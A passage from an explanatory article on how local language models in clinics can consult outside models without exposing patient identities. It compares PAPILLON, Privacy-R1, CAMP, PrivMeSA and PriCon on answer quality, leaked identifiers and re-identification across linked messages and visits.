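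PAPILLON was tested on 237 real chatbot requests, mostly about job applications, company finances and emails. Another language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one ChatGPT or GPT-4 had originally given. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the outside one, 85.5% of the answers passed, and 7.5% of the identifiers reached the outside model. GPT-4o-mini alone passed 88.2% of the time when it received the full request and 77.2% when it received a redacted one. Llama alone passed 81.5% of the time, so using the outside model added only four points.

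PAPILLON did worse on medical questions. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) tested it on exam-style questions with added personal details that the answer did not depend on. With the same local model, PAPILLON answered 49.2% correctly, while Llama alone answered 60.7%. PAPILLON sent at least one unneeded detail to the outside model in 46.7% of the questions. Presidio, the ordinary redaction software, did better on both measures, with 64.2% correct and leaks in 1.8%. A rewriting model that Huang and colleagues trained for the task had 66.7% correct and leaks in 4.2%.

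Rewriting can also add false information. A sensitive detail that was not in the original appeared in 9.2% of PAPILLON's rewrites and 6.6% of the trained model's. One rewrite of a question about a child who turned pale and stopped running added a pet Chihuahua. That detail is probably harmless there, but an invented symptom might cause harm.

An alternative is to send some sentences out unchanged and keep the others in the hospital. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, trained a small program to sort a request's sentences in this way. During training, each request earned

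score = (1 if the answer was good enough, otherwise 0) − 5 × (share of identifiers leaked)²

Squaring the share of identifiers leaked penalizes large leaks much more heavily than small ones. Leaking 10% of the identifiers lowers the score by 0.05, and leaking half lowers it by 1.25. But a good answer that leaks 44% still scores slightly above zero, while a poor answer with no leak scores zero. Hui and colleagues therefore warn against using the system where a hospital needs a guarantee.

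They tested it on medical conversations into which GPT-5 had inserted invented names, clinics, dates and record numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, 89.5% of the answers passed and 5.1% of the identifiers leaked. With PAPILLON, 82.0% passed and 9.2% leaked, and with Llama alone, 55.0% passed. PAPILLON's leakage looks much lower here than in the exam-question test partly because the two studies measure it differently. The 46.7% for the exam questions is the share of questions with any leak, while the 9.2% is the average share of identifiers leaked. The average share for the exam questions is 16.7%.

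### How harmless facts add up

All these systems handle one request at a time, but a consultation often takes several messages, and a patient may return many times. A fact that is harmless in one message can help identify the patient when someone combines it with facts from other messages.

Suppose Larch Street Clinic belongs to a network with 200,000 patients, and an attacker has the network's register, including diagnoses and occupations. Helen Tolliver needs an operation after the ferry collision, and the clinic's local model consults an outside model about the anaesthetic. The table shows how k, the number of people who fit the details disclosed, shrinks with each message. The counts are invented, though 20 acromegaly patients in 200,000 is consistent with the disease's estimated frequency.

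| Message to the outside model | Patients who fit this message alone | Patients who fit all messages so far (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which checks a woman in her fifties needs before a general anaesthetic | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Answers a question about long-term illness: the patient has acromegaly | 20 | 3 |
| Answers a question about a cough: the patient handles birds every day | 40 | 1 |

A program that checked the three messages one by one could approve them all, because each matches at least 20 patients, even though together they match only Helen Tolliver.

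The same thing can happen across visits. Suppose the local model mentions her age group and the birds in March, which fits 12 patients, and only the acromegaly in June, which fits 20. If the provider can tell that both visits concern the same person, perhaps because the clinic's software reuses a patient code, it can look for patients who fit both. If *S*₁ is the set of patients who fit the messages from the first visit, *S*₂ the set for the second, and so on up to visit *T*, then

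k linked = |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*_T|

This is the number of patients who appear in every set. Here it is 1.

Even basic details can set people apart when records accumulate over time. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* (El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2011) used health insurance records for about a quarter of Montreal's population. In a single year's data, very few people had a unique combination of sex, month and year of birth, and the first three characters of the postal code. Over five years, close to 40% did, because people move house and their sequence of postal codes becomes distinctive. A series of clinical notes records many more changes than a series of addresses.

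One approach is to keep a running score of the personal details a user discloses. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) gives each kind of detail a weight, which rises by 30% for every other kind already disclosed. When the total reaches a threshold, such as 2.0, the software replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones. A location has a weight of 0.50 and a medical condition 0.85, so the falconer's town and disease together would score (0.50 + 0.85) × 1.3 = 1.76. Her occupation has no weight, so at that threshold the software would let all three details through, although they would almost certainly identify her. Panjwani tested the method on only four invented conversations.

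Counting the people who fit a description is a better approach, but the local model needs a way to estimate this count, k. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) had a language model estimate k from its general knowledge of population statistics, and tuned PAPILLON's prompts to raise k and the quality of the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, quality rose from 74.7% to 82.8% and k hardly changed, but the share of identifiers leaked rose from 24.9% to 35.8%. The tuning had not penalised leaked identifiers, so a system apparently needs to account for them as well as k.

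### Training a local model to consult discreetly

*PrivMeSA*, published in September 2026, does count both, and it covers consultations with several messages and patients with several visits. The researchers used MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of de-identified emergency visits to one hospital. They trained the system on 7,635 visits by 1,700 patients and ran their main test on 100 other patients with 3 to 10 visits each.

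The local model acts as the emergency doctor. It reads the record, orders tests, and receives the real results after the same delay as in the record. It then predicts the main diagnosis, whether the patient went home, and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital recorded any procedure. Because these are predictions of what the hospital recorded, a high score does not show that the advice would have been good for the patient.

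The local model can consult three outside specialists, all copies of GPT-5.6-Luna with different instructions. None of them can see the record, but each can ask for one more fact before answering. The researchers told the diagnostician to ask about the patient's work and employer, and the clinician to ask about home, household and payment. To check what the local model revealed, they added an invented name, occupation, employer, address and next of kin to each record.

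A separate attacker model then read everything the local model had sent out. It extracted quasi-identifiers such as age, sex, vital signs, means of arrival and main complaint, and a program counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the full collection had a matching visit. The researchers treated a patient as identifiable if ten or fewer patients matched. They took that limit from the US agency that runs Medicare, which does not publish counts below 11.

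During training, the local model tried each visit eight times, and the training made the better attempts more likely. The score for an attempt was

score = share of predictions correct + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

Discretion is the share of the invented personal details that the model withheld. Anonymity is based on log k / log 205,504, where k is the number of patients who fit the details. This ratio is 0 if only one patient fits, about 0.19 if 10 do, about 0.75 if 10,000 do, and 1 if everyone does. The full formula averages it over several groups of details and accounts for what the most informed specialist could work out alone.

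The score penalizes disclosure but does not forbid it. In the simplest case, letting k fall from 10,000 to 10 lowers the score by 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.19), or about 0.22, while one more correct prediction out of three raises it by 0.33. The model could therefore score higher by making a patient identifiable if that led to a correct answer. A model that consults nobody receives fixed values of 0.9 for discretion and 0.65 for anonymity, so it cannot earn full privacy marks.

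After each visit, another local model turns the specialists' answers into general lessons, for example that uncomplicated constipation with normal blood salts rarely leads to a recorded procedure. Before sending a new question outside the hospital, the software looks for a stored lesson that answers it. In a separate run of 897 visits, this cut outgoing messages from 7.02 to 5.98 per visit without lowering accuracy.

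### Results with two local models

The researchers compared the trained system with PAPILLON and with plain delegation, in which an untrained local model consulted the same specialists. The untrained model had instructions not to reveal personal details and to give age ranges instead of exact ages.

| Local model and method | Average accuracy | Visits with a personal detail sent | Visits with k of 10 or fewer | Patients with linked k of 10 or fewer |
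|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B, plain delegation | 42.5% | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, PAPILLON | 42.0% | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, plain delegation | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B, PAPILLON | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

Instructions alone gave almost no protection because the untrained models usually answered when a specialist asked about a patient's job or family. PAPILLON with Gemma protected patients fairly well when the attacker looked at one visit at a time, but linking the visits raised the share of identifiable patients from 1% to 8%.

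The trained system was 15.8 points more accurate than plain delegation with Granite and 2.8 points more accurate with Gemma. Training probably explains much of this gain, because the models it was compared with had none. Gemma working alone, which sent nothing out, scored 48.5% before training and 56.2% after. The trained score was almost the same as that of plain delegation. The researchers do not report a similar test for Granite.

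Gemma scored 56.2% when it sent nothing out and 59.2% when it sent discreet questions, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored 62.3% when it did the whole job itself with the full record. The discreet questions mainly helped with diagnosis, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 38.0%. Gemma alone was slightly better at predicting whether patients went home. With about 450 test visits, chance could account for part of a three-point difference.

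A three-point gain may not justify the extra system for a hospital that needs no help with rare or difficult diagnoses. Training Gemma took 48 hours on two H100 processors, and running a local model adds further cost.

### Where the test is too easy or too hard

The attacker had an advantage that few outsiders, including an API provider, would have, because it could search every patient's vital signs and complaints.

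In other ways the attacker was weak. It was instructed to ignore age ranges and anything that the messages only implied. In one visit by an 81-year-old woman who was short of breath, PrivMeSA described her as an older adult. The attacker did not use that description, so the 22,799 patients who fitted the messages included young ones. It also did not match on test results, medicines or past illnesses, so it would probably have missed the falconer's acromegaly unless that was her reason for coming in.

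The count of exact matches also left out any visit in which the attacker misread a detail, since the patient's own record then no longer matched. That is reasonable for such a count, but a persistent attacker could allow for mistakes and try again.

The count of leaked personal details is narrow too. A job counted as leaked only if the message contained its full title, so the test would have recorded no leak if the local model had written that the patient "flies hawks for a living". The names and addresses were invented and sat in a clearly labelled part of the record, whereas a real note may mention a neighbour or an employer mid-sentence.

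Training also protected only against the kinds of questions it included. A version trained with specialists that never asked for personal information sent a personal detail in 80.8% of visits when tested with specialists that did ask. A provider could unintentionally introduce new kinds of follow-up questions by updating its model. A hospital would need to repeat the test after each change and use ordinary software to block names and record numbers in outgoing messages.

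Even a model that sends no personal details can leave patients identifiable. A shorter training run with one specialist produced such a model, but 61% of patients still had a linked k of ten or fewer. When the model was rewarded for a high linked k instead of a high k per visit, the share rose to 96%. Most patients were already identifiable at the start of that run, so being more careful in one visit rarely changed the score, and the model had little to learn from.

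The 0% result in the main test comes from 100 patients at one hospital, and a true rate of about 3% could still produce it. No hospital has yet reported using the system with real patients. Longer conversations may also increase the risk with some models. *Loose Lips* (2026) measured leaks in conversations between pairs of models and found that, for almost every model, the leak rate per turn was highest in the first one or two turns. But for one small reasoning model, the overall rate rose from about 1.6% with one turn to 4.9% with six.

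### Asking about the disease instead of the patient

The clinic could avoid much of the build-up in the invented consultation by asking general questions. The local model could ask the outside model how acromegaly affects a general anaesthetic and, separately, which jobs can cause a lasting cough. It would then compare the answers with the record and find the link to birds itself. The outside model would not receive the patient's age, sex or occupation. This depends on the local model recognising which questions matter, and a weak one might not ask about jobs.

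General questions still show what the clinic is working on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, give the example of a health authority that asks how to divide scarce supplies among hospitals. The request contains no names or quantities, but a reader could guess that an outbreak has begun. In tests on 100 tasks, a model inferred the user's purpose 93% to 99% of the time after the researchers had removed the sensitive values.

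Their solution, PriCon, has the local model turn the task into a different problem with the same mathematical structure. The supplies become computer chips, the hospitals become computing jobs, and the local model translates the answer back. This cut correct guesses to nearly zero. The method suits planning and scheduling, but there is no obvious way to disguise a question about the airway of a patient with acromegaly and still get useful medical advice.

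The provider also knows which account sent the question. A large hospital may have dozens of patients with acromegaly, while Larch Street Clinic probably has one. If the clinic sends its questions through an account that a software company shares among hundreds of clinics, the provider may not be able to tell which clinic is asking. The software company can still tell, so the shared account does not by itself remove the need for BAAs.
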